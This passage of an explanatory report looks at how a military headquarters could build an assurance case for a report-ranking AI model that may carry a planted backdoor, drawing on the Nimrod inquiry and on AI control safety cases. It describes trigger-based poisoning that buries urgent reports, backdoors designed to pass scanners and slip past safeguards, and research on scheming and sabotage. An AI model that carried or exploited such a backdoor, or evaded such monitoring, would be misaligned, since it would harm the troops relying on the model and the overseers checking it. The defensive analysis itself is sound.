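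The two approaches differ most on insiders. A ban on foreign models does nothing about a bribed or disgruntled employee of an American contractor. Process rules can require a second person to approve every change to the training data, keep signing keys away from engineers and make each person's actions traceable. An insider then needs an accomplice or a way to make the poisoned examples look like honest mistakes. Apollo Research's *Seven Provisions in the National Defense Authorization Act* (2025) argues that sections 1512 and 1513 could help the Pentagon prepare for insiders who poison training data to make a model misbehave on a trigger.

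The insider threats Congress mentions in section 1513 are those from the Pentagon's own workforce. The contractor's employees fall under the clauses on supply chains and tampering, so how strictly the Pentagon treats them depends on the framework it writes.

### Bills that would require disclosure

Two Senate bills would deal with contractors more directly. S. 4656, the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, which Kirsten Gillibrand introduced in June, would require contractors to report a backdoor within seven days of discovering it. They would have 72 hours to report poisoned training or fine-tuning data, an unauthorized change to saved weights, or a compromised supply chain.

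In October Gillibrand and Jim Banks proposed the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act. Vincent reports that it would require large AI contractors to disclose who has access to their models' weights and training, and any sabotage of their data or models. The contractors would have to certify at least every 90 days that this information was still accurate.

Neither bill would clearly cover the ranking model. The October bill applies to companies with AI deals worth $100 million or more. S. 4656 applies to suppliers of "frontier" models that the Secretary has designated as significant for national security. A small model fine-tuned to sort reports probably would not qualify. Both bills would also work only if the contractor noticed the incident and was willing to report it. They could help against an insider whose employer is honest, but not against a contractor that planted the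 backdoor itself.

The authorization act for fiscal year 2027 may include something similar. A House subcommittee's draft would create a central program for reporting, tracking and fixing AI incidents and vulnerabilities, including those that arise during development and testing, according to Mondaq's *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* (2026). The same draft includes a framework for deploying AI models rapidly, according to the House Armed Services Committee. The House passed its version of the act by 216 votes to 212 in July (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). By mid-October, the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved the Senate's version, but the full Senate had not passed it (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*).

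## Structuring an assurance case for a model that may carry a trigger

Even if the headquarters has signed files, clean scans, good results on 30,000 graded reports and a record of exercises with a rigged model, its commander still has to decide whether to field the ranking model. An assurance case connects those results to the decision. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a specific claim about a system holds for a specific use. Engineers call it a safety case when the claim is about safety.

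### Claims, arguments, evidence and defeaters

A claim is a statement that can be true or false. Evidence is a record of something people observed, measured or did. An argument explains why the evidence, or a set of smaller claims, supports the larger claim. The UK Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases* uses the example claim that an aircrew is competent. The argument is that the crew has trained for the task, has practiced it recently and takes regular tests. The evidence includes flying logbooks, but a logbook is good evidence only if supervisors check it every month, so the evidence must include those checks. Similarly, a signature on the ranking model's weights file is weak evidence unless the software verifies it each time it loads the file.

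A defeater is a reason a step in the case might fail. In *Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) distinguish two kinds. An undercutting defeater means the evidence is too weak or irrelevant, for example because nobody has tested the scanner on a ranking model. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false, such as an urgent report that an analyst finds at the bottom of the list.

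Many engineers draw the argument in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which researchers at the University of York developed in the 1990s. Rectangles hold claims, which GSN calls goals, with the top claim at the head of the page. A parallelogram under a goal holds the strategy for splitting it into smaller goals, and circles at the bottom hold the evidence. Rounded boxes at the side give context, such as where people will use the system, and ovals hold assumptions. Arrows run from each goal to whatever supports it. A small diamond marks a goal that has no support yet.

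The diagram makes gaps easy to see, but it can also impress people who have not checked the reasoning. The Military Aviation Authority drew its own example in PowerPoint and advises that a team of operators, maintainers and engineers will build a sounder argument than one expert with special software.

### British practice and the Nimrod

After the Piper Alpha oil platform exploded in 1988 and killed 167 people, Lord Cullen's inquiry led to regulations that required offshore operators to write safety cases. Britain's Ministry of Defence also uses them widely. *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), part of ASEMS, the ministry's online safety guidance, defines a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is "safe for a given application in a given environment".

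Every aircraft on the British military register needs a safety case. For other equipment, the Ministry of Defence's *JSP 815 Element 7* (2026) tells the official in charge of a program to consider whether it needs a safety case or just a simple risk assessment. That official or the user owns the case, and somebody independent checks it. The owner should update it after any "material change" to the equipment, its use or what people know about its risks, and should review it at least every two years.

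Officials can let a project pass a milestone with gaps in its case. Under ASEMS, they should then work out how users will learn about any limits on use, who will enforce the limits, and whether several limits could interact badly.

This practice failed badly in the case of the Nimrod, a reconnaissance aircraft. On September 2, 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan after refueling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Leaking fuel had probably reached a hot pipe in a compartment the crew could not get to. The aircraft had a safety case, which its manufacturer had finished the year before. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, called that case "a lamentable job from start to finish", in a passage quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. It had taken nearly four years and cost more than £400,000. The Military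 Aviation Authority's manual lists some of the errors:

- The case credited the compartment with a system for detecting and putting out fires. It had neither.
- The writers believed that the hot pipe was in use only while the engines started. Crews used it throughout the flight.
- They put the chance of a leak from a fuel coupling at one in a million flying hours. By 2006 the fleet had about one leak every two weeks.
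- They left 40% of the hazards open.

People who flew or maintained the aircraft could have corrected the second and third errors at once. But Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, recalls nobody at the Nimrod's base had helped to write the case and few there knew it existed. Officials signed it off during a PowerPoint session. Everyone involved assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years.

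After two years without incident, users of a ranking model will likewise feel that it has proved itself, but a backdoored model would have the same record until the adversary first used the phrase. Haddon-Cave recommended renaming safety cases "risk cases" and using them to argue that the risks are under control rather than that the system is safe.

The British Military Aviation Authority's *Use of Artificial Intelligence within Systems and Equipment* (2025) covers AI that affects an aircraft's flight or safety. It would not apply to the ranking model, though it offers its principles for wider use. It warns that some risks from AI are hard to quantify and says safety cases should include that uncertainty. It also advises designers to limit what the AI controls, for instance with monitors built from conventional software, and to keep watching for counter-evidence after fielding.

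### A framework for the Pentagon

Kapusta, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*, propose something similar for the US military. Most of them worked in the Pentagon's chief AI office. Every system would have the same top claim, that within its defined scope it will achieve its intended outcomes "without introducing unacceptable risks, throughout its lifecycle". The work has three phases:

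1. *Prepare.* The developers describe the system and its use, split the top claim into smaller ones, and decide what evidence each needs and who will review it.
2. *Establish.* They test, fix problems and test again until the responsible people accept the case.
3. *Maintain.* They monitor the fielded system and reassess it at regular intervals, after major changes, and whenever someone identifies a risk that nobody had anticipated.

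Kapusta and colleagues want a single assurance case because a system can pass separate reviews and still have a flaw that none of them covers. In their example, security testers look for familiar software holes and a safety board checks a robot's mechanical parts, but nobody checks whether a manipulated image could make the robot move dangerously. A backdoor in the ranking model could be missed in the same way, because the acceptance testers measure the model's accuracy and the security team protects the servers.

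The framework counts any event that results in harm, including a report buried on purpose, whereas MIL-STD-882E's definition of a mishap leaves out most sabotage.

The framework leaves the hardest decisions to its users, who must set an acceptable level of risk, choose assessment methods and assign roles. It lists data poisoning among the threats but has no procedure for a model that may already be poisoned. A program office could follow all three phases and still produce an assurance case that misses the danger, as the Nimrod safety case did.

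### Weighing evidence against the opposite claim

Bloomfield and Rushby intend Assurance 2.0 to make it harder to write a bad assurance case. They want each step to be deductive, so that the smaller claims, if true, guarantee the larger one. Suppose the headquarters argues that nobody tampered with the model because nobody tampered with the base model, the fine-tuning data or the training run. The conclusion does not follow, since an engineer could have altered the file while compressing it. The step also needs a claim that the list of routes is complete, which Bloomfield and Rushby call a side claim. Writing it down gives critics a specific claim to challenge.

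They also ask how likely the evidence would be if the claim were false. One measure they discuss, due to the philosophers Kemeny and Oppenheim, is

(P(e | c) − P(e | not c)) / (P(e | c) + P(e | not c))

where e is the evidence and c the claim. It is 0 if the evidence is equally likely either way and 1 if the evidence could not occur unless the claim were true. For the claim that the ranking model has no backdoor, assuming that a clean model always passes, it gives these values:

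| Evidence | Chance that a backdoored model passes | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 30,000 good results, trigger phrase never in ordinary reports | 100% | 0 |
| 30,000 good results, trigger phrase in ten reports a year | 74% | 0.15 |
| Clean result on Microsoft's scan, attacker like the one in its study | 12% | 0.78 |
| Clean result on the same scan, attacker who made sure to evade it | 100% | 0 |

The acceptance test would probably take up the most pages in the case, but it provides little or no support for this claim. How much support the scan provides depends entirely on who the attacker was.

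Bloomfield and Rushby accept that some doubts will remain. They consider a case finished when people have searched thoroughly for doubts and have either answered each one they found or deliberately decided they can live with it. To counter confirmation bias, they suggest writing a countercase, which argues for the opposite of the top claim.

### Safety cases for models that may be hiding something

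AI researchers have adapted safety cases for models that might work against their users. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) lists three kinds of argument: the model is unable to do the harm, controls around it would prevent the harm, or the model can be trusted not to try. The first does not work for the ranking model, which can give a report a low score. The third amounts to claiming that the model has no backdoor. That leaves control, the argument that depends least on knowing what is inside the model.

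Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024) sketched safety cases against scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. They consider arguments from inability and from control, and discuss evidence about a model's actual goals as additional support. Korbak and colleagues (2025), in *A Sketch of an AI Control Safety Case*, worked out a control argument for an imaginary AI agent that might leak a company's secrets. A red team builds versions of the agent that try to leak data, and the company measures how often its safeguards stop them. The case then depends on three claims:

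- The red team got the agent to attack about as well as it could.
- The safeguards work at least as well in real use as in the test.
- The company was cautious in estimating real risk from the test results.

All three also apply to the ranking model. The second is probably the weakest there, because analysts who know that an exercise season has begun will look harder at low-ranked reports than they do in an ordinary week.

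In October 2025, Anthropic went beyond a sketch and published a pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its Claude Opus 4 model. Anthropic concluded that the risk was very low but not completely negligible. METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, reviewed the report and agreed with the conclusion but disputed parts of the argument.

In these cases, a developer can argue that the model is not yet capable enough to scheme, because it would have to plan the deception itself. The headquarters can't make that argument about the ranking model, because a person would have planned the deception.

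### The case for the ranking model

The top claim should bound the harm in a stated use. If it asserted that the model had no backdoor, no evidence the headquarters can collect would establish it. The commander might instead ask for this:

*While this headquarters ranks routine field reports with this weights file and keeps the listed safeguards running, the chance that a hidden trigger delays more than 20 urgent reports by over six hours in the next year is below 0.1%.*

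This claim could be true of a model with a backdoor. The file's cryptographic hash identifies which weights the claim covers. The claim covers only "routine" reports because those that units mark as urgent go straight to an analyst. The commander sets the limits of 20 reports and 0.1%.

Counting reports is a crude way to measure harm, since a single buried warning of an ambush could matter more than 20 other reports. The headquarters could add a second claim for the most serious kinds of warning and support it with a hand-written rule that sends any report mentioning them to an analyst.

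Five branches support the top claim.

| Branch and its claim | Evidence | Strongest defeater | What reopens it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Origin:** the file is what honest training on the declared data produces | Signatures; a repeat of the fine-tuning that gives identical weights | The poison was already in the base model or the declared examples | A new weights file; a security breach at a supplier |
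| **Inspection:** a backdoor of a known kind would probably have shown up | Clean scans; the inspectors' miss rate in a seeded audit | The attacker tried the same scanners first | A new weights file; a newly published way to evade the scanners |
| **Testing:** the model ranks ordinary reports well | Results on 30,000 graded reports | The reports no longer resemble the traffic | A new weights file; a new region, language or report format |
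| **Limits on consequences:** safeguards keep delays within the limit even if the model has a backdoor | Simulated attacks on the working headquarters | The real attack is subtler than the simulated ones | Fewer analysts; a change in how they read the list; a failed exercise |
| **Monitoring and withdrawal:** the headquarters would notice an attack and stop using the model in time | Weekly grading of random reports; timed drills | The fallback model has the same backdoor | An urgent report buried without explanation; a missed drill |

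The testing branch provides almost no evidence about triggers, but the case includes it because a model that often misjudges ordinary reports would delay urgent ones even without sabotage, and its errors would hide a payload. Testing also gives the monitors a normal error rate to compare against.

The origin branch risks counting evidence twice. The headquarters estimated its 1% suspicion before the scan. If good records of the fine-tuning already persuaded someone to choose 1% instead of 2%, the case cannot use the same records to lower the estimate again.

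Any update to the weights file reopens the first three branches. Most of the evidence for limits on consequences still applies, because it concerns analysts and ordinary software, though the headquarters should rerun a few simulated attacks in case the new model spreads its scores differently. If the Pentagon expects new models in the field within 30 days, that is a practical reason to put most of the effort into those limits.

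### Monitoring and withdrawal after fielding

A fielded model can get worse even if nobody modifies it. CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* warns that a system that tested well can fail six months into use as its data or its adversaries change. The British directive on military AI requires monitoring "at an appropriate rate", which leaves each program to set the rate.

The headquarters can calculate what a given rate would catch. It receives about 2,740 reports a day and its analysts read the top 300, which leaves about 2,440 unread. If an attack buries n urgent reports and analysts read a random share s of the unread ones, the chance that they see at least one buried report is

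1 − (1 − s)^n

Reading 1% of the unread reports is enough to expose an attack on 2,000 of them, but an attack on 21, one over the commander's limit of 20, has a 19% chance of being detected. Raising that chance to 95% would mean reading about 13% of the unread reports, or about 325 extra a day, which would more than double the analysts' work. The commander has to staff the extra reading, accept a higher limit, or rely on other safeguards against small attacks.

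The case should also name who can withdraw the model, on what evidence and how fast. One buried report with no explanation might be enough to start a search for similar reports, and three that share a phrase might be enough to switch the model off. The headquarters should then keep the suspect file for investigators and rerank the recent reports with another program.

If the same contractor fine-tuned both the current and previous versions of the model, or both came from the same base model, going back to the previous version may not remove the backdoor. Matsuoka describes a related danger with AI agents, whose backups can restore the hidden instruction. An older, simpler ranking program from another supplier is a better fallback, even if it ranks less well, and the headquarters should practice switching to it.

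### Multiplying the numbers

Suppose that the headquarters scans the model, finds nothing and puts the chance of a backdoor at 0.12%. It also runs 60 simulated attacks on different days with different phrases, and its safeguards keep the delays within the limit every time. The zero-failure bound on the chance that an attack gets through is then about 5%. If someone did plant a backdoor and uses it this year, the obvious calculation is

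0.12% × 5% = 0.006%

This is far below the commander's limit of 0.1%. But the multiplication is valid only if the 5% figure holds for the backdoors that pass the scan, which were probably made by the most capable attackers.

If the attacker knew which scanner the headquarters would use and made sure that the backdoor passed, the scan provides no evidence. The chance of a backdoor is still 1%, and

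1% × 5% = 0.05%

This is within the limit too, though only by a factor of two. If the attacker also knew the safeguards and designed a payload to slip past them, the 5% becomes 100%, and

1% × 100% = 1%

The headquarters is back at its original suspicion, ten times over the limit, with every test result unchanged.

Nobody knows how well informed the attacker was, but the headquarters can calculate how much that matters. The next table shows the effect, assuming that an attacker who knew both the scanner and the safeguards always succeeds and that any other attacker faces the original 12% and 5%.

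| Chance that whoever planted a backdoor knew both | Chance of a successful attack |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.006% |
| 1% | 0.016% |
| 10% | 0.11% |
| 50% | 0.51% |
| 100% | 1% |

The top claim holds only if this chance is below about 9%. The whole case therefore depends on who could have learned the headquarters' methods, which neither the scan nor the exercises measured.

### Common-cause failure

Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one event defeats several safeguards that seemed separate. The first Ariane 5 rocket, launched in 1996, had two computers for measuring its motion, one of them a backup. Both ran the same software, and the same error shut them down within a tenth of a second of each other. The rocket broke up less than a minute after launch.

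Separate teams can also make the same mistakes. In a 1986 experiment, Knight and Leveson had students at two universities write 27 versions of one program independently, then ran each on a million inputs. Versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if failures were independent, partly because some parts of the problem were hard for everyone.

For the ranking model, the common cause is most likely a person or a document. A test plan that lists both the scanners and the analysts' reading habits would reveal both to an attacker who obtained it. The headquarters can withhold the choice of scanners from the contractor and the schedule of checks from whoever picks the scanners.

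It can also prefer safeguards that still work when the attacker knows about them, such as random spot checks. An attacker who knows that analysts read a random 1% of the reports that would otherwise go unread still cannot predict which ones, so they can only respond by keeping the attack small. A check that always covers the bottom 100 reports is useless once the attacker learns of it. The last row of the table is therefore a worst case for safeguards that depend on secrecy.

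A safeguard is especially valuable if it is simple enough that it may have no faults. Littlewood and Rushby (2012) studied systems that pair a complicated part with a simple, possibly perfect one. The chance that both fail is at most the chance that the complicated part fails times the chance that the simple part is imperfect, even if nobody can show that their failures are independent. Suppose a backdoored model always buries reports that contain its trigger phrase, but a separate rule sends every report marked urgent to an analyst. The analyst will still see every marked report unless the rule has a fault, and a mathematical proof could make a fault very unlikely. But the rule won't catch urgent reports that units forgot to mark.

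### Combining evidence conservatively

Even if the headquarters knows nothing about how two safeguards depend on each other, it can rely on the fact that two events cannot both happen more often than the rarer one does. With a 0.12% chance of a backdoor and a 5% chance that an attack gets through, the chance of both is at most 0.12%. This is 20 times the product of the two probabilities and just over the commander's limit. This bound also depends on the 0.12% estimate, which would be worthless if the attacker knew the scanner.

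Conservative Bayesian methods deal with doubt about the figures themselves. An expert states a failure rate y and a remaining doubt x that the true rate is worse. The method then assumes the worst that fits this statement, which is that the rate is exactly y if the expert is right and 100% if the expert is wrong. The chance of failure is then

x + y − xy

Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) analyzed claims of this kind for safety-critical software. Under this rule, someone who is 99% sure that a system fails less than once in 100,000 uses can claim only that it fails less than about once in 100.

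Suppose the headquarters takes its 60 successful exercises to mean that it is 95% sure that at most 5% of attacks get through. The conservative figure is 0.05 + 0.05 − 0.0025, or 9.75%. Suppose it is also 90% sure that the scan misses no more than 12% of backdoors. By the same rule, the scan's miss rate becomes 21% and the chance of a backdoor after a clean result 0.21%. The product is now

0.21% × 9.75% ≈ 0.02%

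This is more than three times the first estimate but still well within the limit. However, it assumes that the doubts about the scan and the safeguards are unrelated. If both come from the same 10% chance of a well-informed attacker, the estimate is the 0.11% in the table. The headquarters therefore cannot account for a common cause by being pessimistic about each number separately.

Dependence matters less where a claim needs all of its parts to be true. Barrett and colleagues examined a small piece of a safety case about AI and cyberattacks, with seven parts that all had to hold. They combined confidence in the parts in two ways. The first method multiplies the confidences, which assumes independence. The second adds up the doubts and subtracts the total from 100%. They list independence as an assumption of both, but the second gives a valid lower bound without it. Under either method,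 95% confidence in the whole piece required about 99.3% confidence in each part. With lower confidence in the parts, the first method gave 20% and the second gave zero.

### Are such numbers worth having?

Critics object that these calculations make guesses look more precise than they are. The 1% suspicion is invented, the scan's miss rate comes from 41 models with one trigger and one payload, and the 5% comes from 60 exercises. Multiplying them gives 0.006%, which looks like a measurement, and a busy commander may remember it without the assumptions behind it.

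Some of the people who developed these methods share the concern. Bloomfield and Rushby advise against numerical ratings in most cases and prefer judgments such as low, medium and high. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) repeats their view that no single measurement can express confidence in a case. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) calls the "calculus of confidence" a research topic and notes that engineers often deal with each doubt until they judge the result "adequate". Others count defeaters and report, for example, that they have resolved eight of ten. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) notes that critics have found limits to this method too. One problem for the ranking model is that counting would give "the attacker knew our methods" the same weight as a missing signature on a form.

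The numbers are still useful for seeing which assumptions matter. Under different assumptions, the same test results gave figures from 0.006% to 1%, either of which could be called "low". The calculation also showed that another thousand graded reports would change nothing, while finding out who had seen the test plan could settle the question. Bloomfield and Rushby themselves recommend trying a range of probabilities for this purpose. Barrett and colleagues found credible figures very hard to get but thought that trying to get them improves a case.

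Numerical claims are also easier to disprove. The Nimrod's safety case called fuel leaks improbable, a word too vague to refute on its own, but tied the word to a rate of one leak in a million flying hours. Anyone who compared that rate with the maintenance records would have seen the mistake.

The headquarters should keep the calculation but report the range and the assumption behind each end, because a slide showing only 0.006% would be worse than one with no number.

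### Who should challenge the case, and who accepts the risk

The headquarters should write the case itself, with the analysts who use the ranking. The contractor has to supply evidence but has an interest in the conclusion. Haddon-Cave wanted military safety cases brought in-house for similar reasons, after seeing consultants with little practical knowledge of the equipment produce large volumes of paper.

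Someone other than the case's author should then look for flaws in it. Barrett and colleagues recommend challengers from outside the developer whose explicit goal is to find them. The Military Aviation Authority does not specify who the independent reviewer must be, as long as commercial interests, colleagues or rank do not unduly influence them. A captain who reports to the commander would not qualify. Reviewers also need to know how to inspect a model, and the headquarters may have to hire people who do.

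The challengers' most useful task would be to write a countercase. Assuming that the contractor planted a backdoor, they would read the list of scanners and safeguards as a well-informed attacker would and describe an attack that delays more than 20 urgent reports. If they find a plausible one, the headquarters has to change a safeguard or weaken the claim. If they fail after a serious attempt, that is some evidence against the bottom rows of the table, though its strength depends on how good the challengers are.

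Accepting the remaining risk is a separate job. In British military aviation, a named person, the duty holder, can accept it only if satisfied that it is tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable. Under the Pentagon's safety rules, a military department's top acquisition official accepts the most serious risks, and lower-level officials accept lesser ones. The users' representative must also agree to accept the more serious risks.

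The decision on the ranking model should belong to the commander whose troops would suffer if a warning went unread. The program office has a deadline to meet, and the challengers would lose their independence if they approved the result. The commander should sign for both the 1% and the 0.006%. The signed acceptance should list the safeguards as conditions and include an expiry date. It should lapse the same day if the headquarters loads a new weights file or cuts the analysts who do the spot checks.
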